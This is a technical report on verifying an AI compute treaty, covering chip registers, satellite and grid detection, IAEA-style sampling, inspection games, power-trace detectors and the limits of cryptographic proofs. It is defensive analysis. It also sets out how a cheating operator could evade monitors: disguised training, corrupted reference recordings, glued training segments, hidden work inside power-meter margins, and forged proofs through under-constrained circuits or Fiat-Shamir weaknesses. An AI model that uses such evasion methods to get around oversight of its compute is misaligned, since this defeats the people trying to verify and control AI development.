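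The check on diversion is a register of chips, backed by inspectors who count a random sample. A diverted chip leaves a gap between what the factory shipped and what the inspectors find. Chips could also report their own locations, signing each message with a secret key. A cheater who extracted the key could make a different device answer in the chip's place, and MIRI notes that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which they expect to be too easy to hide.

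Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A thousand chips need only the sort of cooling plant that hospitals and hotels have. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public images, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the study was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a state could put such a site on the seabed, but that this would be much harder than hiding it on land because the state would need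 ships to build and maintain it.

Parshall is more hopeful about finding small clusters. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, some 20 times the average for an American household, while most businesses use much less power outside business hours. There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%. But that utility wanted to find the culprits because they were stealing from it, whereas a Chinese utility would be on the prover's side.

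A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to spot, so Parshall turns to random inspections. The United States has about 235,000 sites large enough to mask a 16-chip cluster. A cheater who wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations within two years would need about 130 of them, and fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random inspections are much less practical at the running example's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which would take only two clusters. For the same 95% chance, inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of the sites over the two years, or about 91,000 a year, and this assumes they never overlook a cluster.

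### Stalling and open breakout

The thousand-chip cluster needs only 12 days, so a two-week dispute over visas could give China time to finish the run and move the weights. To counter this, the treaty can set a deadline for access and make refusal itself a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have a precedent for treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a deeper violation. Teague and colleagues also observe that a state that closed off stretches of sea or rejected underwater surveys would raise the suspicion it was trying to avoid. But delay alone is weak evidence, since a compliant government may also want time to cover up unrelated military secrets.

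An open breakout, in which the state expels the inspectors, grows more dangerous over the life of an agreement if the state keeps adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which computing power keeps growing. The later in the pause a country secretly resumes work, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the two countries have reason to keep cooperating only until month 18.9, though the exact month depends on the numbers chosen. The same problem applies to open breakout. If China doubled its declared chips, it could finish a given run in about half the time after expelling the inspectors. The designers therefore need to update the threat model as the number of chips grows.

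### The running example as a table

The table below covers an undeclared run of 10²⁴ operations in China. The costs are rough estimates and exclude any penalty. If an H100 costs about $31,000 and lasts four years, the chip time for the run is worth about $250,000. The cost of hidden or diverted chips is the price of 1,000 H100s. A patient cheater might spend less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware for a slower run, split among clusters too small to require registration, would cost about $1.6 million. For altered chips and sensors, the cost ranges from the OC4 budget to the OC5 budget. The last column gives the assumption that must hold for each check to work.

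| Class of cheating | Rough cost | Check that should catch it | Assumption behind the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facility | $1.6 million to $31 million, plus the building | Satellites, grid data and intelligence work | The site is big enough to notice, and China has not falsified the grid data |
| Diverted or unrecorded chips | Up to $31 million | Chip register and physical counts | The register was complete when the agreement began |
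| False description of declared work | $250,000, plus the extra computation for a disguise | Recomputation and power measurements | China cannot predict which work the verifier will rerun |
| Forged or selective logs | $250,000, plus staff | Commitments and a total of all chip time | The verifier can account for a large site to within three hours a year |
| Altered chips or sensors | $10 million to $1 billion | Design reviews, seals and tests of random samples | The verifier can recognise an altered device |
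| Corrupted reference data | $250,000, plus the staged examples | The verifier's own examples, run on trusted hardware | Those examples resemble the site's real work |
| Stalling inspectors | Almost nothing | A deadline, after which refusal is a violation | The deadline is shorter than the run, and Washington will enforce it |
| Open breakout | $250,000 | None needed, since the expulsion is public | Washington can respond before China gains its advantage |

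## Setting the rates of missed violations and false alarms

A verifier cannot check everything China does with its chips, just as American inspectors could not open every missile. It checks a sample, using instruments that sometimes give wrong readings, so it has to accept some chance β of missing a violation and some chance α of accusing an honest state. The designer chooses α and β, then works out how much checking is needed to achieve them.

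### How many items to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the items in a large store are false, and inspectors pick n of them at random. Each pick lands on a genuine item with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false item is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the items are false and the inspectors make 300 random picks, they miss every false item with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/f picks, where f is the fraction of items that are false. This number does not depend on the size of the store, so 300 picks work about as well for a million items as for 100,000. But if the cheater falsifies half as many items, the inspectors need twice as many picks for the same chance of finding one.

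In a small store, the inspectors do slightly better than this, because each item they find to be genuine leaves fewer that could be false. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. It applies the idea to satellites that might secretly carry nuclear warheads, and inspectors would visit each satellite at most once.

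The IAEA uses a formula for this kind of sampling:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the store, and D is the number that a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors pick n of the N items, they miss any given false item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all D with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

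For example, suppose a store has 1,000 containers and the tolerated miss rate is 10%. If each container holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state must empty ten of them to get 8 kg. Then β^(1/D) is 0.1^(1/10), or 0.794, and the inspectors need 1,000 × 0.206, or 206 samples. If each container holds 8 kg, the state needs to empty only one, and the inspectors must check 900. The table gives the number of samples from 1,000 items for other cases.

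| Items falsified | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 5 | 44 | 130 | 370 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

A cheater therefore prefers a few large falsifications to many small ones, so a verifier should want the items to be small. In an AI agreement, this is a reason to make the operator log its work in short stretches instead of as one long job.

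The cheater can instead take a little from every container. Removing 8 grams from each of 1,000 containers also yields 8 kg. Every container the inspectors pick will then be short, but only by 1%, which a crude instrument will not detect. The IAEA therefore divides its samples among several methods, using quick measurements on many items to find empty containers and precise measurements on a few to find small shortages.

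The detection probability is then the chance of selecting a false item multiplied by the chance of recognising it. If inspectors check 900 of 1,000 containers and one is false, an instrument that recognises it 80% of the time lowers the detection probability from 90% to 72%. When there are many false items, a weak instrument mostly means that inspectors have to check more items. If 1% of a large store is false and each check recognises a false item only half the time, they need to check about 600 items instead of 300 for a 95% chance of detection.

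### The rates the IAEA has used

The advisers who proposed the significant quantity in the 1970s also recommended that the agency have at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). Cochran notes that these too were only guidelines.

The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists a "high" detection probability of 90% and a "low" one of 20%, and puts the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a "medium" level of 50% and gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate. It warns that inspectors may not achieve the detection probability they planned, because the sample-size formula leaves out instrument errors.

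If each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a false item, and the item stays in the store through ten independent inspections, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Repeated inspections help little if the state can make a bomb, or finish a training run, between two of them.

### When measurement error hides the loss

Inspectors cannot count nuclear material in liquid or powder form as items, so they compare the amount in a plant's records with the amount they measure. They call the difference *material unaccounted for*. It is rarely zero, even when nothing has been taken, because every measurement is slightly off. A state can exploit this by taking an amount small enough to pass for measurement error.

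Kuperman and colleagues work out the consequences for a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant takes in 800 tonnes of fuel a year, with an uncertainty of 1%. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, is 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

The 246 kg figure is the sum of two margins. It implies that the fuel contains about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium, 1% of which gives a standard deviation of about 75 kg for the measurement error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant with no real loss will appear to have lost more than 123 kg (1.645 standard deviations) in 5% of years, so inspectors have to set the alarm threshold there. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 123 kg, for a total of 246 kg, to trigger the alarm in 95% of years.

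A state that took 8 kg in a year would set off this alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than a state that took nothing. The inspectors could lower the alarm line until they caught an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, but they would then also accuse an honest plant in about 94% of years. Only better measurements would let them catch most losses of this size without frequently accusing honest plants.

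Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not the error from a badly calibrated instrument, which is the same every time. The IAEA's expected uncertainties for whole plants date from the 1970s, and the 2022 glossary still lists 1% for plutonium reprocessing. Weekly inventories would make a sudden loss of 8 kg stand out, because the plant would handle about 143 kg in a week and a 1% error would be about 1.4 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. A state could also take 150 grams a week, which is within the weekly error, just as 8 kg is within the yearly one.

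The IAEA acknowledged that it could not reach a 90 to 95% probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity at such plants, and adopted a weaker goal based on what its measurements could detect. It also relies on seals and cameras, although cameras cannot cover every pipe and tank.

### What an alarm means

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of inspections take place in a state that is cheating, that the test catches 90% of cheaters, and that it wrongly flags 5% of honest states. In 1,000 inspections:

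- 10 involve cheating, and the test flags 9 of them.
- 990 involve honest states, and the test flags about 50 of them.

Of the 59 or so alarms, only 9 are real, so an alarm means cheating about 15% of the time. That would rise to 48% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, or to 67% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% but cheating occurred in 10% of inspections. Nobody knows how often a rival state actually cheats, and two governments may start from very different guesses. After the same alarm, Washington can therefore be fairly sure of a violation while a neutral observer is doubtful.

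An alarm should therefore prompt a second test before any accusation. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms and 2 or 3 of the false ones. When both tests raise an alarm, the cause is cheating about 77% of the time. But the system now catches only 81% of cheaters, because a violator missed by either test goes undetected. The second test also takes time, and it adds little if the same fault, such as a shared calibration error, can cause both tests to err.

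Designers sometimes accept false alarms to catch more violations. Kuperman and colleagues describe how this can backfire. Frequent alarms interrupt a plant's work, and its operators may start to ignore them or even switch off the detectors.

### Why inspectors choose at random

As before, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the detection probability exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty). Adding a second test weakens deterrence because it lowers that probability from 90% to 81%. The single test deters a state whose gain is up to nine times the penalty, but the two-stage test does so only up to about four times. Even a 20% chance of detection is enough if the penalty is more than four times the gain. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes an opponent of this kind, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. It exploits every gap in the monitoring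 but complies when detection is likely.

The rule treats the detection probability as fixed, but a cheater will look for the times and places where it is lowest. Mathematicians model this as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an opponent who decides whether and when to cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the subject to work by Dresher and Kuhn in the early 1960s on checking arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Avenhaus and Canty later studied cases in which a late detection is worth less than an early one, according to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

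A small game in Dresher's style shows why the inspector has to be unpredictable. The inspector can make one visit in two months, and the other side can cheat once. The other side gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and it sees whether the visit has taken place. If the inspector always visits in the same month, the other side gains 1 by cheating in the month without a visit.

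Now suppose the inspector comes in the first month with probability p. Cheating at once is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the cheater can cheat safely if the visit has already happened and will otherwise comply. The inspector does best by making the two equal, which gives p = 1/3 and cuts the cheater's expected gain to 1/3. Tossing a fair coin would be worse, since waiting would then be worth 1/2. The inspector should hold the visit back more often than not, because an unused visit still deters cheating later.

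If the cheater could not see the visit, a fair coin would reduce its expected gain to zero. A visit to a missile base is hard to conceal, but a verifier that recomputes old training records can keep secret which ones it has checked. China would then never know that the month's checks were over.

If inspections are expensive and everyone complies, the inspector is also tempted to stop inspecting, which makes cheating attractive again. Maschler studied inspectors who can announce a plan and stick to it. If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating, a binding promise to inspect at random 26% of the time is just enough to make compliance the better choice, assuming that every inspection finds the violation. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections can serve as that promise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors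 apply this in practice by randomising sites, times and items so that a state never knows which ones are safe to use for a violation.

### An experiment on a real chip

The best recent figures for an AI monitor come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that trains AI models. Kimpson placed a coil around the power supply of one GPU, an Nvidia H200, and recorded its current for 23.4 hours, in 62 runs, while the chip was idle, training or doing inference.

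Kimpson then fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (idling and declared inference). The detector flags any short window of current that does not resemble these recordings, so the verifier needs no examples of cheating. To test it, Kimpson disguised forbidden training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, varying its timing, padding it with extra work and capping the chip's power. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of forbidden training, disguised or not.

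For continuous monitoring, Kimpson raised an alarm only when the detector flagged three windows out of five, which suppresses isolated mistakes. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest windows, independently of one another, it would flag three windows in only about two of every million groups of five. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

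The monitor depends heavily on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any operator would notice. A corrupted reference is much more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor could miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarm on declared work, so it would appear to work perfectly. A verifier can expose the problem by running some forbidden training itself and checking that the alarm goes off.

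One false alarm in 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day for one chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could be very different, because one alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the site runs from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day.

For the site to average one false alarm a day, each chip could raise only one every 274 years. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 chip-days of declared work without an alarm, or 300 days on 1,000 chips. Parshall's search for hidden clusters on the power grid has a similar problem. The detector raised no false alarms in 336 hours, but that shows only that the rate is probably below 0.9% an hour, which would still allow about 1,800 false alarms an hour across the roughly 200,000 feeder lines in the United States.

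A second test could make this many alarms manageable if no person has to handle each one. For example, the verifier could respond to every alarm by recomputing one minute of the chip's declared work. At the original speed, recomputing 270,000 minutes a day would occupy about 190 chips, or 0.2% of the site. At the top of the confidence interval, the share would be about 1%. Recomputation would show whether the declared work was real, but it might not reveal what else the chip did in that minute.

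The verifier could also count each chip's daily alarms. An honest chip would average 2.7 a day, and if the alarms were independent, fewer than one in a million honest chips would reach 15 on a given day. A chip that trained for hours would probably raise well over 15. But false alarms often share a cause. If the operator introduced an unfamiliar but permitted model on 10,000 chips one morning, all of them might raise alarms together. A cheater could also spread its training thinly across the site's chips, so the verifier would need to track the site's total alarms as well.

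### Keeping false alarms down over years

If independent daily tests each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest state has a 97% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) makes the general point that independent tests with a fixed false-alarm rate are certain to raise a false alarm if they go on forever. An agreement should therefore state the period that α covers. Keeping the yearly rate at 5% would require a daily rate of about 0.014%.

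The verifier can keep a running score instead of judging each day separately. Suppose that a daily test flags 5% of honest days and 50% of days with cheating. The score starts at 1. A flag is ten times likelier under cheating, so the verifier multiplies the score by 10 after a flagged day. After an unflagged day, it multiplies the score by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. For an honest state, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0.5 ÷ 0.95) = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If the verifier raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever accusing an honest state to at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Two flagged days in a row at the start would take the score to 100 and raise the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues use the same inequality in their simulations of a data centre's power draw, to combine many short windows into one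 test with a limited total false-alarm rate.

The guarantee delays detection when a state starts to cheat after a long honest period. The score sinks towards zero during that period and then takes many flagged days to recover. The verifier can restart the score every month to detect new cheating sooner, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Recomputing a sample

Sampling works for computation in the same way as for containers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a job divided into 1,000 blocks, of which a cheater has falsified 100. Recomputing ten blocks chosen at random gives about a 65% chance of catching the cheater, because the chance that all ten are genuine is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Recomputing 29 would raise the chance of detection to about 95%.

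The prover has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check, so that it can't prepare only those. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on the wires into and out of a cluster that fingerprint all the data passing through. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it.

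A very large site is a hard case because a violation can be a tiny share of its computing. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 280,000 of them, or 0.03%. An inspector would need to sample about 9,400 random chip-hours for a 95% chance of hitting at least one from the hidden run. Ten H100s could recompute that sample in about 39 days if the records include everything each chip received. Sampling therefore takes little compute even for a very small violation at a very large site.

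The verifier should sample random combinations of chip and time rather than entries in the operator's log, because a sample of log entries can never include a run that the operator left out. If the verifier asks what a particular chip was doing at 3 a.m. on 9 June, the operator has to present some work or claim that the chip was idle, and a power meter can test that claim.

All this assumes that the verifier can recognise a false result when it recomputes one. AI chips round their arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers changes the rounding, so an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original. A verifier that allows for such differences also lets a cheater alter results within the same margin. For inference, Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the verifier knows the exact chip model, software, number format and number of requests the chip processed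 together. In those conditions, reruns matched to the last bit, except with some software whose order of addition varies. Honest work should then always pass, so any mismatch would be suspicious.

An exact match can also help expose a chip secretly processing extra requests, because the number of requests usually affects the rounding. But Cankaya found that this effect disappeared when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), so extra requests might then leave no trace in the output. Using a little of every chip-hour in this way is like taking 8 grams from every container.

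Training is harder to repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs starting from different random weights end in different but equally valid models, so the verifier must at least begin from the prover's own snapshot. Even then, *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in systems that developers have optimised for speed, and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. A tighter limit catches more false runs but also rejects more honest ones, so the designer has to set it with both errors in mind.

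A cheater can also concentrate the falsehood in one place. Baker and colleagues describe a "glue-ing" attack, in which the prover joins segments of different training runs and presents them as one run. Almost every segment is genuine and will pass, and only the joins are false. If there is one false join among 1,000 segments, recomputing 29 segments at random would catch it 2.9% of the time. The verifier can add targeted checks, for example wherever the weights change unusually fast, but it should keep some random checks because a cheater who knows the targets will avoid them.

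### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a detector catches every case of four disguises and none of a fifth. Its average detection rate in a test with equal numbers of each would be 80%, but a state that knew about the fifth disguise could use it every time and never get caught. Soundness requires a limit on the miss rate for every method in the threat model, so the designer needs the detection rate for the method the detector catches least often.

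Kimpson's figure of at least 99.9% holds for each of the five disguises, not just on average. If the 188 episodes were independent, catching them all would suggest a miss rate below about 1.6% for more episodes of the same kind, but it would not limit the miss rate for a sixth disguise. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it, as a state would. Random sampling has an advantage here because its probabilities come from the verifier's choice of what to check, so they hold against any opponent who cannot predict or influence that choice, as long as the verifier recognises a false item when it sees one.

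For sensors, one can try to calculate the worst case directly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) does this for a power meter that the prover cannot touch. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the prover controls. A cheater can run its declared work using as little energy as possible. Because the verifier has to allow for an honest operator who used more energy on the same work, the cheater can use the difference for hidden work.

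They measured how much this energy use varies on Nvidia A100 chips and assumed the values most helpful to a cheater. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work may use a faster one. A chip that spends half its time on declared work could use the other half, at double speed, to do a full period's worth of hidden operations. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since a real cheater might not achieve all the favourable values at once. But they also found a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity while drawing the same energy as honest work.

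The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the conditions it observed and the prover accepts every other restriction considered. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that fraction is 5,900 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days. Even with all those restrictions, the verifier would therefore need other checks besides a power meter to enforce that threshold at a large site.

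## What a cryptographic proof of compliance guarantees

Kimpson tested a power detector against five disguises, but those tests don't show how it would perform against others. Cryptographic proofs can limit every method of cheating, including methods nobody has thought of yet. But that limit applies to a mathematical statement, while a treaty covers machines and the people who run them.

### The definition

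*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) described a kind of proof in which the verifier asks questions and accepts a small chance of error. For a statement n bits long, it suggested a probability of about 1/2ⁿ of accepting a false statement and about 1 − 1/2ⁿ of accepting a true one. Cryptographers now define completeness and soundness for a proof system in the same way as for a treaty inspection, but with "the statement is true" in place of "the prover complied". β is therefore the maximum probability that a false statement passes, whatever the prover does. Most of the difficulty in using such proofs in a treaty comes from substituting the truth of a statement for the prover's compliance.

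Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, gave a game that shows how the questions work. The prover has a map of towns and roads. It wants to show that it knows a round trip visiting every town exactly once, without revealing the trip. On a large map such a trip can be extremely hard to find, though anyone can check one. Each round goes like this:

1. The prover copies the map, secretly shuffles the names of the towns, and commits to the shuffle and to every road on the copy.
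2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover opens all its commitments, and the verifier checks that the copy is the original map with the names shuffled. On tails, the prover opens only the roads on the round trip, and the verifier checks that they form one loop through every town.

If the map has no round trip, the prover can commit to a faithful copy, which fails on tails, or to an invented map that has a round trip, which fails on heads. It can't switch after the toss, so it passes each round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. An honest prover passes every time.

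Inspectors who sample a large store will probably miss a single false container. In the map game, however, a false claim fails half the rounds, even if adding just one road to the map would have made the claim true.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) calls a proof *zero-knowledge* if it conveys nothing except that the statement is correct. In the map game, the verifier sees either a shuffled map it could have made itself or a loop through randomly named towns, and neither helps it find the trip.

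### What the prover can compute, and what it knows

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the prover cannot open a commitment in two different ways. Some commitments make this impossible even for a prover with unlimited computing power, but the short fingerprints used in practice do not, because many files share each fingerprint and a powerful enough computer could find two that match. A system that uses these fingerprints is therefore sound only against a prover with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such a system an *argument* and reserve "proof" for a system that is sound against any prover, although most people use "proof" for both. Nearly all systems that produce short proofs of long computations are arguments, so a verifier that uses one must also assume limits on what its rival can compute.

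Plain soundness guarantees that a statement is true, while *knowledge soundness* also guarantees that the prover holds the information that makes it true. Suppose China publishes the fingerprint of an AI model and then proves that "there is a set of weights with this fingerprint that gives this reply". The fingerprint is perhaps 32 bytes long and the weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, so an enormous number of possible files share the fingerprint. For any given reply, some of those files would almost certainly produce it. The statement is therefore true whichever model China used, so plain soundness guarantees nothing useful here.

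With knowledge soundness, China must actually have such a file. Since it cannot feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint, it must have the one it committed to. Blum describes a zero-knowledge proof as strong evidence both that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it. The map game has knowledge soundness because a prover ready for either result of the toss must have both the shuffle and the loop, and anyone with both can work out the trip.

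### Which kind of cheater is a state?

Cryptographers usually assume one of two kinds of opponent. A *semi-honest* party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a *malicious* party may do anything. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), added the *covert* adversary, which may also do anything but does not want to be caught. They thought this accurately described behaviour in many commercial, political and social settings. Their definition still covers every method of cheating, but it requires only that the honest side catch a cheat with some fixed probability instead of near certainty.

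Accepting a lower probability of detection greatly reduces the work a protocol requires. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) shows how to convert a protocol that is safe only if everyone follows the rules into one that catches a cheat with probability 1/4. The new protocol takes roughly twice as much work to run as the original. By the deterrence rule used earlier, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. The method also needs most of the participants to be honest. A treaty between two states has no honest majority once one of them cheats, so other countries would have to take part.

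Being caught must also have consequences, but in the original covert model the honest side could not prove to anyone else that the other had cheated. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls this a drawback that rules out many practical uses. It builds on a 2012 extension by Asharov and Orlandi, in which the honest side obtains evidence that any third party can check. Washington would need such evidence to persuade its allies, because Beijing could otherwise claim that the American equipment was faulty.

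The covert model fits a state that wants the agreement to last and would lose what it gained by cheating if it were exposed. It fits badly if cheating could win a decisive lead in AI, or if the state already plans to leave the agreement. A government can also secretly move from one position to the other while a treaty is in force. It seems safer to assume a malicious prover wherever strong soundness is easy to achieve, as it is for commitments, and to rely on deterrence only where checking everything would be impractical.

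### True statements and false pictures

In the cryptographer's model, even a malicious prover can only send messages, whereas a state can also build a second data centre or tamper with a meter.

Suppose China flawlessly proves that no training run in its committed log used more than 10²⁴ operations. China could still have recorded one run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations as four runs of 5 × 10²³, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. The proven statement would be true, but it would not express the rule the negotiators intended. They would have to specify that a model's total includes the operations used to train any earlier model it started from. They would also need a definition of training that a program can apply, and a state would search that definition for loopholes.

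The log's figures might come from counters in the chips. If engineers have altered the counters, China will be proving only that it added up false numbers correctly. One remedy is to have each chip sign a report of what it is running, a feature called *remote attestation* that some AI chips already offer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, this requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to have that trust in each other's chips.

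No statement about the log can cover a machine that never wrote to it. An unlogged thousand-chip cluster in a warehouse would not make China's proof false or harder to produce, so the verifier still needs chip registers and searches.

### Why more rounds may not help

Twenty rounds of the map game multiply to one in a million only if the prover has a fresh 1/2 chance of failing in each round. Suppose the verifier's coin is an electronic random number generator, and there is a 1% chance that Chinese engineers have altered it so that they can predict the results. They would then know which map to prepare every time. With q for the chance of an altered device and k for the number of rounds,

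P(false accept) = q + (1 − q) × 2⁻ᵏ

The risk is 1.1% after ten rounds, just over 1.0% after twenty, and 1.0% after a thousand, because nearly all the risk that remains after the first ten rounds comes from the generator. Adding a second generator from a different maker would cut that risk to 0.01% if the two were altered independently, but an intelligence service that can reach one supplier may well be able to reach both.

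The inspector could toss a coin to supply the randomness for 20 rounds, but the computer that checks the answers is harder to replace. If someone has altered it to accept everything, the false-accept rate is 100%, no matter how small β is in the theorem.

### Questions that the prover asks itself

A live exchange of questions is inconvenient when there are millions of proofs to check. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir found a way for the prover to send the whole proof in one message. The prover runs its commitments through a *hash function*, which scrambles any file into a short string of bits, and uses those bits in place of the verifier's coin tosses.

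The prover can now also retry in private. With 20 rounds, a cheating prover needs about a million attempts before the bits happen to suit the maps it prepared. A machine making a billion attempts a second would take a millisecond. With 100 rounds, a billion such machines would need about 40,000 years. One-message proofs therefore need a far smaller error than live ones.

The security theorem behind this method treats the hash function as perfectly random. No real hash function is, since anyone can read its code and compute its output. For years, the only known cases where this difference broke soundness involved protocols deliberately designed to fail. Then *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that soundness can also fail for GKR, a standard, widely studied proof system. Roughly speaking, the paper constructs programs that contain the hash function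 and can use it to compute in advance the questions that a proof about them must answer. A prover can then make the verifier accept a proof of a false output.

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Green warns in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that idealised models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in the real world. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result theoretically exciting but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the examples are still highly contrived. This is less reassuring for a treaty than for ordinary commerce, because a state that is allowed to write the program whose output it must prove can deliberately write a contrived one.

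Both governments could guard against this by reviewing the program before they accept any proofs about it. If they need to convince only each other, they can also go back to live questions. A record of a live exchange would not convince a third country, though, because the two sides could have staged it.

### Missing equations and unread assumptions

More mundane mistakes have also broken proof systems. To prove that a computation was correct, an engineer must first turn it into a set of equations, called a *circuit*. If the engineer leaves out a necessary equation, the circuit is *under-constrained*, and false answers can satisfy the remaining equations.

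Suppose a site must report how many full blocks of five units of computing it has used. It has used 17 units, which is three blocks with two units left over. The circuit checks that 17 = 5 × blocks + remainder, but the engineer forgot to require that the remainder be less than five. The site can then report no blocks and a remainder of 17, and its proof will pass. Auditors have repeatedly found such omissions in real systems. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because honest proofs still work. Another recurring mistake is to leave the statement being proved out of the hash that generates the questions, which lets a cheater change the statement without changing the questions.

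Engineers can reduce these risks with *formal verification*, in which they write the design and its security theorem in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The result still depends on their assumptions and on how they phrased the theorem. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and listed four axioms that Lean accepts without proof. One states that an interface in the processor model is switched off. That may be reasonable, but the theorem does not cover a machine with the interface on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that Lean code carries an important signal, but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

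### FlashProve

The most advanced public example is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare, and presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026). FlashProve produces a zkSNARK ("zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"). This is a single short message that proves the prover has the model's weights without revealing anything about them. The proof is sound against provers with bounded computing power. Because FlashProve relies on a hash function, it doesn't need a trusted setup, the secret starting numbers that some other systems require.

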